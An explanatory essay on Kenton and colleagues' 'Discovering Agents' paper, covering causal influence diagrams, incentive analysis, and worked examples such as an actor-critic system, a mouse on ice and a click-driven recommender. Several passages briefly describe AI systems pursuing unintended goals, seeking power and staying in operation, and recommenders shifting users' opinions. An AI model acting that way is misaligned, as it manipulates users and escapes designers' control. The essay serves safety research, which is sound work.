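# Zachary Kenton on why AI safety needs a way to detect agents and their goals

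## Why Kenton wants a test for agents

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses its actions for their effects. A chess program picks moves that lead to checkmate, and a recommendation algorithm picks posts that people will click on. Much AI safety research is about what such a system would try to achieve and whether its designers would want that. To study this, a researcher has to know where the agent is, which is not always obvious. A machine-learning system can have several components, each adjusting to a different target, and the behaviour that matters may come from all of them together.

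Zachary Kenton is an alignment researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He came to the field from string theory and cosmology, as OATML, his former research group at Oxford, notes in *Zac Kenton*. In August 2022 he was the first author of *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a test for agents. The paper defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy (the rule by which they choose actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) wrote a short version for DeepMind's blog, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, and Kenton posted a longer one on the Alignment Forum, also titled *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022).

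The case for wanting a test is separate from the definition, so a reader could accept the case and still think this particular test fails.

### Reading incentives off a diagram

The test supports a method of safety analysis in which researchers draw a decision problem as a causal influence diagram (CID). In this graph, squares are decisions, diamonds are utilities (what the agent optimises), and circles are chance variables (everything else). Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides, and all other arrows show causal influence.

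DeepMind's post opens with a single-step decision problem. S₁ is the initial state, A₁ the agent's decision, S₂ the next state and R₂ the reward. The agent sees S₁ before it acts. S₁ and A₁ together influence S₂, and S₂ influences R₂. For a cleaning robot, S₁ could be where the dirt lies, A₁ which way the robot goes, S₂ the condition of the room afterwards, and R₂ a score for cleanliness. The diagram doesn't specify the robot's policy, which assigns an action to each thing it might observe. An optimal policy maximizes the expected reward.

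From such a graph researchers can read off an *instrumental control incentive*, which is an agent's incentive to influence a variable because doing so raises its utility. The exact definition comes from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*; Tom Everitt, the first author, later worked with Kenton on the test. Take a decision D, a variable X and a total utility U. Let U(X_d) be the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under some decision d, while everything else ran as it does under the agent's actual policy. Given what the agent observes, o, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

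E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

Suppose the agent could choose its effect on X separately from all its other effects. If that choice would change its expected utility, X is a tool for the agent.

Looking for an incentive doesn't require computing these expectations. Everitt and colleagues proved that a CID with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility. In the one-step problem, S₂ meets this condition because A₁ → S₂ → R₂ is such a chain. S₁ does not, because no arrow leads from the action back to it. A chain shows only that the incentive exists for some way of filling in the numbers, while the absence of a chain rules it out for every way of filling them in, provided the diagram represents the design accurately.

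An incentive in this sense is a property of the decision problem and need not be anyone's motive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a later work on intention in AI systems, distinguishes intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy, from an instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over the variable.

### From dangerous goals to a test

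Across the paper and the two posts, Kenton and his co-authors argue from four premises to a conclusion, though they do not number the steps.

1. Systems that competently pursue goals can be dangerous.
2. An analysis of incentives can reveal such dangers before anyone trains the system.
3. That analysis presupposes which parts of the system are agents, and modellers usually just assume this.
4. A wrong assumption can make an unsafe design look safe.

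Therefore, safety research needs a principled way to tell which parts of a system are agents.

The reasons for thinking that goals are dangerous differ from text to text. On the forum, Kenton says his team worries about AGI systems (artificial general intelligence, with wide-ranging abilities) that "knowingly act against the wishes of their designers", and in particular about agents with a goal the designers did not want. In the paper, Kenton and his co-authors claim only that goal-directed agents "might be dangerous", depending on how they pursue their goals, and they give two other reasons. Goal-directed behaviour, which aims at some outcome, can become pathological in conditions the designers did not anticipate. Many different goals also favour the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, a point they take from Stephen Omohundro's 2008 work. The blog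 post states only the positive aim, which is AGI that pursues the goals its designers intended.

Later in 2022, Kenton and other members of DeepMind's safety team distinguished two technical causes that could give a system a goal nobody intended. One is specification gaming, where the training feedback is bad and rewards outputs that a competent, well-motivated system would not choose. The other is goal misgeneralisation, where a system meets situations unlike its training data and stays competent but pursues something other than the intended goal. The two can occur together. The team thought that if misaligned AI did cause an existential catastrophe, the most likely story involved both causes and a system that seeks power because power gives it more options. They did not estimate how likely such a catastrophe was.

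The standard illustration of the second premise is a recommendation algorithm that earns utility from clicks. The posts it shows influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks and so the algorithm's utility. The algorithm may therefore gain by shifting those opinions, for example with posts that provoke strong emotions, if emotional users are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues could identify this problem and propose a repair without building anything. They suggested rewarding the algorithm for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts, so that its utility would not depend on the user's changed opinions.

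Researchers have since used the path test on real training methods. *MONA* (2025) describes a way to stop reinforcement learning (training by reward) from producing plans that collect reward over many steps in ways the designers did not intend. It includes a proof that, when choosing the action at step i, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from that step to the end, while a MONA agent has one over only the current state and rewards. The proof takes a few lines and consists almost entirely of checking which chains of arrows exist. The result holds for a real system to the extent that the diagram describes that system accurately.

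The method requires the modeller to identify agents in advance, because someone must sort a CID's nodes into decisions, utilities and the rest before the analysis can begin. When Everitt and colleagues list the limits of their approach, they mention that the modeller must know the causal relationships between the variables, but not that the modeller must also know which variables are decisions. This can be hard to determine. Kenton and his co-authors point out that advanced reinforcement-learning systems can combine components that are not agents by themselves and go through several phases of training with different goals, and that a goal-directed whole can emerge from this.

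DeepMind's blog presents this premise as a question about how anyone knows that a CID accurately models a training setup. The paper's abstract states more bluntly that modellers often just assume the causal model without much justification, and that their failures can lead to mistakes in the safety analysis. Kenton and his co-authors support that "often" with examples rather than a survey. Two of the earlier diagrams they criticise come from papers that Everitt co-wrote, so the charge of careless modelling applies partly to their own group.

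One of the two is the repaired recommendation algorithm, which Everitt and colleagues had judged free of any incentive to control the user's opinions. But the model of the user is commonly built from past data about real users. In that case, if people began to react differently to the content they see, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the policy trained on them. Kenton and his co-authors read this as goal-directed influence on the user, which the diagram had ruled out. Everitt and colleagues had warned in their text that the model must predict the clicks of the original user, without including the effect of earlier posts, but their diagram is the same whether or not the model does this. The example is good evidence that this kind of analysis can wrongly clear a system. It is weaker evidence for a test of agency, because everyone involved agrees that the recommender is the agent.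 The paper has another example, in which the mistake is about who the agent is.

The texts also differ slightly on what the test would deliver, and the claim should be judged by the more careful versions. Both posts say it would give "an extra layer of assurance" against modelling mistakes. Kenton's forum post concludes that the algorithms describe an experiment that can be done to assess whether something is an agent. The paper makes nearly the same statement but adds "in principle and under some assumptions". The abstract of the 2023 journal version, as reprinted by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, adds that the method works from a given set of variables.

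### The actor and the critic

One common design in reinforcement learning has two components. An actor selects an action, A, and a critic supplies advice, Q, which lists the expected reward for each available action. The action leads to a state, S, which determines the reward, R. In Kenton and his co-authors' model, the actor's only goal is to follow the advice, so its utility is the number the critic gave to the chosen action, Y = Q(A). The critic's goal is for that number to match the actual reward, so its utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is zero when the advice was exactly right and falls with the square of the error.

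Suppose, as a made-up example, that going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 3. If the critic advises (5, 3), the actor goes left and gets a reward of 1, and the critic's utility is −(1 − 5)² = −16. If the critic advises (1, 3), the actor goes right and the critic's utility is 0. If the reward for going left then changes to 4, the critic learns to advise (4, 3) and the actor goes left. An onlooker would see a system that steers towards reward.

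But a modeller might treat the critic as the only agent, which seems reasonable because the actor has no estimates of its own. Q is then the only decision and W the only utility, and the actor's choice becomes a chance variable that the critic has to predict. In the resulting diagram, neither S nor R lies on the path from Q to W. The path test therefore finds no instrumental control incentive on either, and the modeller concludes that the system is not trying to influence its state or its reward. Kenton and his co-authors call this incorrect "in an intuitive and practical sense", and the toy numbers support their judgment.

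They credit the example to Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, who raised it with them privately in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis with CIDs. The worry was fair at the time. That year, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) presented the diagrams as a way to identify algorithms with problematic incentives. Its method took an agent as given and identified what that agent could have an incentive to observe or control. A modeller who had picked the wrong agent would get a wrong answer, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the mistake. Actor-critic is also a design that modellers could expect to meet.

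In the new procedure, the experimenter changes how parts of the system work and observes which components adapt. When the experimenter changes how actions lead to states, the critic revises its advice, but the actor carries on as before if the advice is held fixed. The actor does respond to a change in how Y depends on the advice. The procedure therefore finds two agents, an actor with decision A and utility Y and a critic with decision Q and utility W. This result shows that the critic-only diagram is wrong, because it leaves out the actor's decision and utility.

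That diagram has a second fault, which this explanation leaves out. It has no arrow from Q to A, and the false verdict depends on that omission. With the arrow, the chain Q → A → S → R → W would run through the state and the reward, and the path test would flag both. A modeller who regarded the actor as a mere mechanism, but remembered that the critic influences it, would have avoided the mistake without noticing a second agent. So the example does show that a wrong view of who the agents are can produce a false verdict of safety, but ordinary care about causes might have been enough to catch this one.

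The two-agent diagram shows that the old conclusion was unfounded, but it doesn't provide a new one, because the instrumental control incentive is defined only for a single agent with a single decision. Kenton and his co-authors say that someone would need to develop a concept for several agents, and that it should capture the joint influence of A and Q on S and R. This work still remained to be done a few months later, when *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) described the extension to several agents as an important next step.

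That step may be harder than it sounds, because W scores only the piece of advice that the actor took. In the first version of the example, left gives a reward of 1 and right gives 3. The advice (1, 0) sends the actor left, where the reward matches the advice, so the critic gets a perfect score even though the system has earned the lower reward. If the reward on the right were 3 only on average and varied from one occasion to the next, the critic would score strictly better by steering the actor left. The paper rules out such advice by stipulating that the critic states the expected reward for every action, but the formula for W does not rule it out. A concept of joint influence would have to cover both cases, since the pair affects R in each, and ideally it would also distinguish the one in which they aim at a high R.

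Kenton and his co-authors get around the problem for this system by drawing a coarser diagram with one agent and only some of the variables, which they consider accurate but less detailed. In that diagram, the path test does find an incentive on S and R. The two diagrams therefore give opposite results for the same system, and since each has one agent, a modeller could not decide which to believe by counting agents. In a comment under his forum post, Kenton said he expected this kind of simplification to preserve the presence of agency but not the exact number of agents, though he had no results on it.

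Roman Leventov, who commented on the post at length, thought that one agent was the better model even in full detail. He redrew the diagram from the one-step actor-critic algorithm in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. In his version the action is still a decision, but the critic's estimate is part of the mechanism behind it rather than a second agent's decision. This fits the textbook algorithm well, since the critic's errors there are used to adjust the actor's policy, not to guide each move beforehand. If the merged agent optimises reward, the chain from A through S to R returns, and so does the incentive. Leventov and Kenton's group would then disagree about the number of agents but agree that the system has an incentive to influence its state and its reward.

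## Agents defined as systems that would adapt to different consequences

Kenton and his co-authors start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that it is often useful to understand a thing's behaviour as an attempt to achieve an objective. They take from him the idea that an agent acts for reasons, meaning that it picks an action because it expects the action to bring about an outcome it wants. The paper puts "expects it" in quotation marks, and its definition of an agent requires only that the system would adopt a different policy if its actions had different consequences. This should be true of a system that acts for such reasons, but the definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or desires.

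A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this description. If its customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would probably change its price. A rock exactly the right size to block a pipe does not fit, because although it is optimal for stopping the water, it would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe. Someone who observed the firm and the rock in only one situation would see an optimal result in both cases, and could not tell which would adapt if the situation changed.

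Comparing situations also keeps the definition from applying to everything. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that a modeller can describe anything as an optimiser by giving it a utility that is the same whatever happens. Applied to the rock, that description makes no false predictions, but no informative ones either. They therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the world around it, which is close to what Kenton and his co-authors require.

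### A mouse on ice

In the paper's simplest worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands where it intends with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

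A mouse that goes right can succeed in two ways. It can arrive on the right when the cheese is there, or slip to the left when the cheese is there. Its chance of success is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and going left gives the remaining 0.30. Other settings of the ice and the cheese change the answer:

| Lands where it intends (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Success going right | Success going left | Better choice |
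|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |

A mouse is an agent if it knows when the better choice has flipped and switches sides in response. A mouse that turns right out of habit does just as well in the first row, but it wouldn't adapt to the change, so, like the rock, it is not an agent.

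The last row shows that an experimenter has to make a change large enough to alter the best choice. When q falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the best choice stays the same, so the cheese-seeking mouse and the habitual one behave alike. The mouse also has to know about the change. If someone moves the cheese in secret and the mouse keeps going right, the experimenter has learned nothing about whether it is an agent.

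### Adding mechanisms to the diagram

An ordinary causal influence diagram represents the mouse's situation as a chain, D → X → U, from its decision through its position to its utility. These are *object-level variables*, which take a new value each time the mouse sets off. Kenton and his co-authors pair each one with a *mechanism variable*, which determines how the object-level variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the decision is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for the position is the slipperiness of the ice, p, and the mechanism for the utility is the distribution of the cheese, q. A *mechanised causal graph* shows both kinds of variable.

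Causal modellers commonly assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one does not change the others. That is reasonable for the ice and the cheese, but not for the policy, which changes when either of them does. The mechanised graph therefore has arrows to the policy from both the slipperiness and the cheese distribution. These arrows run against the object-level chain. For example, the decision affects the position, but the slipperiness, which governs the position, affects the policy, which governs the decision.

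The two kinds of variable correspond to two kinds of experiment, which *Reasoning about Causality in Games* distinguishes. An experimenter can intervene before agents settle on their policies, so that they can take the change into account, or afterwards, when they can't. Suppose the mouse plays the game repeatedly and learns only from earlier rounds. To intervene on a mechanism, the experimenter salts the ice in every round, and the mouse has time to adjust. To intervene on an object-level variable, the experimenter waits until the mouse has finished learning, then picks it up and puts it on the left in a single round. To measure the policy itself, the experimenter watches many rounds (strictly, infinitely many) after learning has settled.

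### Telling a goal from a means

The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse wants only the cheese. To separate what an agent values for its own sake from what it merely uses, Kenton and his co-authors ask two questions about each arrow between mechanisms:

1. Does the policy still respond to the variable's mechanism once the experimenter has cut that variable's effects on everything else?
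2. Does the response vanish once the experimenter has cut the effects of the decision itself?

If both answers are yes, the arrow is a *terminal edge*. The experimenter cuts an effect by changing the mechanisms of the downstream variables so that they no longer depend on the variable in question, and by making sure the agent knows about the change.

The experimenter first removes the effect of the mouse's position on whether it gets cheese, by giving it cheese half the time wherever it ends up. Going right and going left now have the same chance of success, however slippery the ice is, so the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice. The answer to question 1 is therefore no, and the position mattered to the mouse only as a means of getting cheese.

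The utility has no effects in this diagram, so there is nothing to cut and the policy keeps responding to where the cheese is. For question 2, the experimenter puts the mouse on a random square regardless of its choice. Its choice no longer affects whether it eats, so it stops responding to the cheese distribution. The answer to both questions is yes, so this arrow is terminal.

Question 2 is meant to exclude things that change with their surroundings but not in order to bring about any result. It may look redundant for a mouse, but the recommendation algorithm at the end of this section contains one such thing.

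### From experiments to a labelled diagram

Algorithm 1 builds the mechanised graph. For each pair of variables, the experimenter fixes all the others, varies one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. If it does, the experimenter draws an arrow, which represents a direct influence because everything else was fixed. The experimenter then asks the two questions about every arrow between mechanisms and marks the terminal ones.

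The algorithm tries every combination of settings of the other variables if necessary, because a single setting can hide an arrow. With q fixed at 0.5, for example, both directions succeed half the time whatever the ice is like, so an experimenter who tried only that value would miss the arrow from the ice to the policy. When a reader of Kenton's forum post asked how much computation the method needed, Kenton replied that he hadn't considered this in great detail but thought the running time grew with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs grows that way, but the number of combinations to try for each pair can grow exponentially, and ten other variables with two values each have 1,024 combinations. The paper notes that more efficient discovery methods exist for some kinds of graph.

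Algorithm 2 turns the result into an influence diagram without further experiments. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Each group of decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges, directly or through others, belongs to a separate agent. For the mouse, this reproduces the original diagram with one decision, one utility and one agent. Algorithm 3 does the reverse, converting an influence diagram into the corresponding mechanised graph.

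### What the theorem guarantees

Kenton and his co-authors prove that if a system is a game whose players satisfy five assumptions, Algorithms 1 and 2 together recover its true diagram, including who the agents are and what each optimises.

The most demanding assumption is that every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation it could face, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms. Another assumption, nearly as demanding, is that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way, with the agent aware of the change. The other three are more technical. Agents break ties in a fixed way, so they never switch policy for no reason. Terminal edges enter only the mechanisms of decisions. Each linked cluster of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent.

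The core of the proof that the procedure finds a decision is an experiment in which each variable on the path from the decision to the utility copies the one before it, so that choosing 1 yields a utility of 1 and choosing 0 yields 0. An optimal agent chooses 1. The experimenter then reverses the last step, and the agent switches to 0, which reveals the arrow from the utility's mechanism to the policy. If the experimenter cuts the decision's effects instead, every policy scores the same and the tie-breaking rule keeps the agent's policy unchanged, so the arrow is terminal.

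Real systems rarely respond optimally, but the extreme experiments that the theorem allows can partly compensate for this. A sluggish mouse might change its habit only when switching would raise its chance of cheese by more than 0.5. With q at 0.1, going left is better by 0.40, so the mouse keeps going right and seems as unresponsive as a rock. If the experimenter dries the ice completely (p = 1) and always puts the cheese on the left (q = 0), going left is better by 1, and the mouse switches. An experimenter can often arrange such extremes in a software simulation, but this would be much harder with a system already in use among real people.

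The theorem also has a limit that better experiments would not remove. It assumes a system that already contains agents and shows that the procedure finds them. It doesn't show that everything that passes the tests should be called an agent, because the assumption about terminal edges rules out non-agents that would pass. According to the paper, under weaker conditions Algorithm 2 still finds the decisions but may also report false ones. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, a later post by some of the same researchers, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues write that when one mechanism adapts to another, it "may belong" to a decision, and that the criteria become exact only if the agents are ideal game-theoretic players.

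### Two agents with one utility

The assumption that each cluster belongs to a single agent fails in assistance games, which matter for AI safety. In these games, a human and a robot act in turn and receive the same utility, which depends on the human's preferences. The human knows these preferences, but the robot has to infer them from the human's actions. Both players' policies respond to the mechanism of their shared utility, so terminal edges run from it to every decision in the game. Algorithm 2 therefore groups all the decisions into one cluster and identifies the human and the robot as a single agent.

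Kenton and his co-authors think the mechanised graph is correct here and the error lies in the rule that sorts decisions into agents. The error is serious for their purposes because the robot is designed to defer to someone who knows more than it does, and a modeller cannot use the merged diagram to study the robot's incentives towards that person. They hope to repair the rule, perhaps by checking whether the policies within a supposed agent depend on one another in a circle, as they can when the players know different things.

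A common utility is a poor guide to whether several agents act as one. Suppose two people want to meet, and both get a utility of 1 if they meet at the station and 2 if they meet at the café. If each expects the other at the station, neither gains by going to the café alone, so they may keep meeting at the station. A single agent in control of both would send them both to the café.

It can also make sense to treat a group as one agent when its members want different things. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who had different preferences about pollution and voted on how much their country should produce. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, these predictions had 89% less error when countries followed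 the median vote, but 9% more when a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone. They consider a one-agent model valid if interventions on the detailed system have the results that the simpler model predicts. They also proved that the one-agent diagram of the actor-critic system is valid by that standard, which Kenton and his co-authors had suggested without an argument.

### The recommender and its click model

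The procedure can also produce a misleading diagram even when it labels every agent correctly. This happens with the recommendation algorithm that Everitt and colleagues redesigned. The algorithm earns utility from predicted clicks and, according to their diagram, has no incentive to change the user's opinions.

Whether that is right depends on where the click model came from. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that new users click on 50% of calm posts and 30% of angry ones, but that people who have seen many angry posts become angrier and click on 80% of them. Past records mix the two groups and show a 60% click rate for angry posts. A model fitted to those records predicts more clicks for angry posts, so the algorithm recommends them. If angry posts had not changed people's opinions, the records would have shown 30%, and the algorithm would have recommended calm posts. The policy therefore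 depends on how users change, and the mechanised graph has a chain of arrows from how recommendations influence users, through how the model predicts clicks, to the policy.

A different click model would break this chain. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a redesign that learns a person's preferences, freezes the resulting model and rewards the algorithm according to its predictions. If the frozen model captures users as they were at the start, it predicts a 30% click rate for angry posts whether or not people would later grow angrier, so the algorithm recommends calm posts either way.

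Algorithm 2 would not expose the difference between the two click models, which appears only in the mechanised graph. The click model's predictions respond to how users change, but they are not a decision. The predicted clicks have no effects in the diagram that an experimenter could cut, so the response can't vanish and the answer to question 2 is no. The arrow is therefore not terminal, and Algorithm 2 ignores it. The algorithm returns the diagram that Everitt and colleagues drew, with the right decision and utility, and the path test gives the same reassuring answer as before.

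Kenton and his co-authors call the algorithm's influence on users goal-directed because they reason that only a system that would adapt can be trying to influence something systematically. This makes adaptation necessary for trying, but not sufficient. The algorithm also adapts only to changes that reach the training data. If users began to react differently after the model was fitted, the predictions and the policy would stay the same until someone refitted it. But in the example above, the algorithm does recommend angry posts because they make people angrier, and a safety analysis ought to reveal that.

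Breaking the chain doesn't make a recommender harmless, either. Farquhar and colleagues ran a simulation in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. Recommenders trained without an incentive to control preferences still shifted them, though less than ordinary recommenders of similar accuracy did. Even random recommendations had some effect. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) had raised the further problem that an incentive to control one variable can produce the same behaviour as an incentive to control another that moves with it. An algorithm might therefore shift opinions systematically without any incentive to control them.

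Kenton and his co-authors write that the recommender example casts doubt on graphical incentive analysis and on six published applications of it, and that the analysis can be trusted only when no mechanism other than a policy has an arrow coming into it. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, later stated the condition as a requirement that no other mechanism, including another agent's policy, adapts to the change in question. The paper describes the condition as often reasonable, since mechanisms in many systems are independent. But it fails whenever designers train one part of a system on data about people whom another part influences, and a modeller who draws only the influence diagram will not see the failure.

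## Hard cases and objections to the definition

### Thermostats, reflexes and trained policies

A thermostat turns a heater on when a room is cold and off when it is warm, which looks like pursuing a goal. Kenton and his co-authors imagine changing the heater so that it cools the room instead. The thermostat would still turn the heater on when the room was cold, so by their definition it is not an agent. But designers who knew about the change would probably have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent by the same definition.

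Kenton and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would usually have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent. The policy is frozen once training ends, and by itself it is generally not an agent.

Kenton and his co-authors admit that having to consider a system's origin may seem inconvenient. They accept this because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them, and anyone looking for goal-directed behaviour will often want to include that source. This fits how people think about made things. A rock that blocks a pipe by accident is not an agent. But if a plumber had chosen the rock to fit, they would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the rock together would pass the test. The two rocks could be identical except for their histories. *When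 Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly classifies a thermostat on its own as a delegated system rather than an agent.

Including the creation process can, however, point safety researchers to the wrong goal. Suppose a programmer trains a robot mouse in rooms where the cheese is always on a yellow tile, and the robot learns to go to yellow tiles. If an experimenter moves the cheese to blue tiles and retrains the robot, it learns to go to blue tiles, so the test identifies cheese as the goal of the robot and its training together. But the robot already in use will still walk past cheese to reach a yellow tile. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, one of the two causes of unintended goals that DeepMind's safety team described. Testing the robot without its training process doesn't reveal this goal either, because the robot's policy is frozen and so it doesn't count as an agent.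 An experimenter could discover the goal by moving the tiles and watching the robot, but under the definition that isn't evidence of agency.

Ryan Carey, a co-author of the incentive analysis that the test is meant to support, raised other borderline cases in a comment under Kenton's forum post. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and, if so, how accurate the ant's belief about the coming battle must be. He reasoned that an action can't change the policy that produced it, so a policy can respond only to something that represents the action's effects. He asked which of a policy's causes count as such representations, and doubted that the question has an objectively right answer.

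Tom Everitt replied that people would have different reflexes if they had evolved under different conditions. A reflex therefore comes from "an agentic decision by evolution", much as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He said the same about the ant. He also wanted to think further about what he called "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and don't just inherit agency from evolution, design or training. The ant probably wouldn't quite qualify, but a human would, because humans can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

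In his reply, Everitt explains where the adaptation happens, but he doesn't tell Carey what counts as a representation. The definition doesn't need an answer, since it depends only on whether the policy responds. The drawback is that a reflex and a carefully considered plan both belong to agents, and differ mainly in whether the adaptation takes generations or minutes. The idea of a proper agent would distinguish them, but Everitt described his thoughts on it as half-developed.

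### A language model with fixed weights

Language models usually have fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts) while people are using them, so a modeller might class them with other frozen policies. But Kenton and his co-authors say their method reliably classifies humans as agents because humans usually adapt when they learn that their actions have different consequences, and it is easy to tell them so in words. An experimenter can also describe such a change to a language model in words. The paper doesn't discuss this case, so extending its remark about humans to language models is an inference.

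Suppose a language model controls the heater by sending "on" and "off" commands and is instructed to keep the room at 20 degrees. A technician then tells it that the heater now cools the room. A capable model would probably start sending "off" when the room is cold. Its weights haven't changed, but it has adapted to the heater's new effect, which the thermostat couldn't do. To check that the model is choosing commands to control the temperature, the technician could tell it that the heater is disconnected. Its commands should then no longer depend on whether the heater would warm or cool the room.

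Whether the model is an agent depends on what counts as its policy. If the policy is the rule by which it responds to temperature readings, the technician's message changed the policy, and the model meets the definition. If the policy is the function from everything the model reads to everything it writes, the message was another input and the policy stayed the same. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about policies in general. An observer who counts any change in output as adaptation will call a policy adaptive, while one who notices that the same input always produces the same action will call the same policy fixed.

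The stricter reading would also rule out people, because an observer could describe a person as a fixed function from everything that has ever happened to them to what they do next. It would be odd to judge people by the looser reading and language models by the stricter one. On the looser reading, a language model that changes its plans when it is told about new consequences is closer to a proper agent than the ant is, because it adapts without retraining. This holds only for changes the model understands and believes. A model might adapt to a rewired heater but not to something less familiar, and the definition doesn't specify how many such failures an agent may have.

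### Which variables the model includes

The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and his co-authors show this with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, the blueprint determines what thermometer someone builds, and the thermometer determines whether the reading is correct. The same procedure gives the thermometer three different labels:

| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading |
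|---|---|---|---|
| All three | decision | chance | utility |
| Without the blueprint | not included | decision | utility |
| Without the reading | decision | utility | not included |

With all three variables, the designer would draw a different blueprint if builders read blueprints by another convention, or if people measured temperature on another scale. The second row has no blueprint, so a change of scale appears as a change in the thermometer. In the third, the designer seems to draw the blueprint to get a particular kind of thermometer for its own sake.

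Kenton and his co-authors don't think these results contradict one another, because the thermometer's mechanism differs between the first two rows. In the first row it is how builders turn a blueprint into an instrument, and in the second it is which thermometers get built. They also find each description reasonable in its context, since people speak both of deciding on a thermometer and of deciding on a blueprint for one.

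More generally, if the modeller leaves out a utility but includes its direct causes, the procedure labels those causes as utilities. If the modeller leaves out a decision, the procedure labels its direct effects as decisions. If the model left out the cheese, for example, the mouse on the ice would seem to value being on the right for its own sake. Similarly, if a recommendation algorithm earns utility from clicks, but the model includes users' opinions and not their clicks, changing opinions could seem to be the algorithm's goal in itself, and a designer might look for the cause in the wrong place.

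Kenton thought a coarser model could change these labels but would probably still contain an agent. The paper warns, however, that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure discovers an agent at all. This warning seems right, because the procedure finds a decision through something the decision affects, either a utility or a variable on the way to one. It will find no agent in a model that includes the mouse's choice but nothing that follows from it.

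Abel and colleagues build a broader argument on this dependence. They start from an account on which an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer can't establish any of these four conditions without first making a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. For the boundary, they use Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, which may or may not be part of the person depending on the activity. They call the four choices together a reference frame and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to one.

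They cite the causal definition to support their claim about the source of action. They say that in some cases one plausible set of causal variables reveals an agent and another reveals none. They quote the journal version of *Discovering Agents* as saying that discovering an agent is relative to a choice of variables. This is some confirmation from the definition's proponents, though Jonathan Richens is an author of both papers. The thermometer doesn't demonstrate their claim, because all three models of it contain an agent, and they give no example of their own. They describe their arguments as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

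The causal definition partly answers their claim about goals. They point out that an observer can attribute a goal to anything, even a broken thermostat whose output is always 20 degrees, and that a constant reward of zero is consistent with any behaviour. This is a serious problem for someone who only observes, but an experimenter who intervenes can do better. The theorem assumes that the mouse breaks ties in a fixed way, so a mouse indifferent to every outcome would never change sides when the cheese moves. If the mouse does change sides, the experiment rules out the zero reward.

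A result that depends on the choice of variables can still be informative, since experiments can prove a modeller wrong about any given set of them. But the dependence does weaken the "extra layer of assurance" that Kenton and his co-authors hoped the test would provide. The modeller no longer has to guess which parts of a system are agents, but has to guess which variables matter, and no step in the procedure detects a missing one. Kenton and his co-authors recommend including whatever an agent might influence or value, and making sure it is clear how to measure and change each variable. A modeller who follows this advice will still leave out users' opinions if they haven't thought of them.

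### What makes a variable a mechanism

The modeller must also decide which variables are mechanisms. Carey thought the definition works well on diagrams whose variables are already neatly divided into mechanisms and object-level variables, but that applying it to a physical system requires a way to make that division. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) later showed how much this division matters. Two of its four authors, Matt MacDermott and Everitt, also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*.

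In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse sees whether the cheese is to its left or right and then goes towards it or away from it. The cheese's position therefore affects both what the mouse does and whether a given move gets it the cheese. If the modeller draws the position as an ordinary variable, the diagram has no mechanisms for the algorithm to examine, and it finds no agent. If the modeller draws essentially the same causal model with mechanism variables, the algorithm finds one. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the original paper did not define what makes a variable a mechanism. They avoid the problem by defining their own measure of goal-directedness without mechanism variables, although that measure also depends on which variables the modeller chooses.

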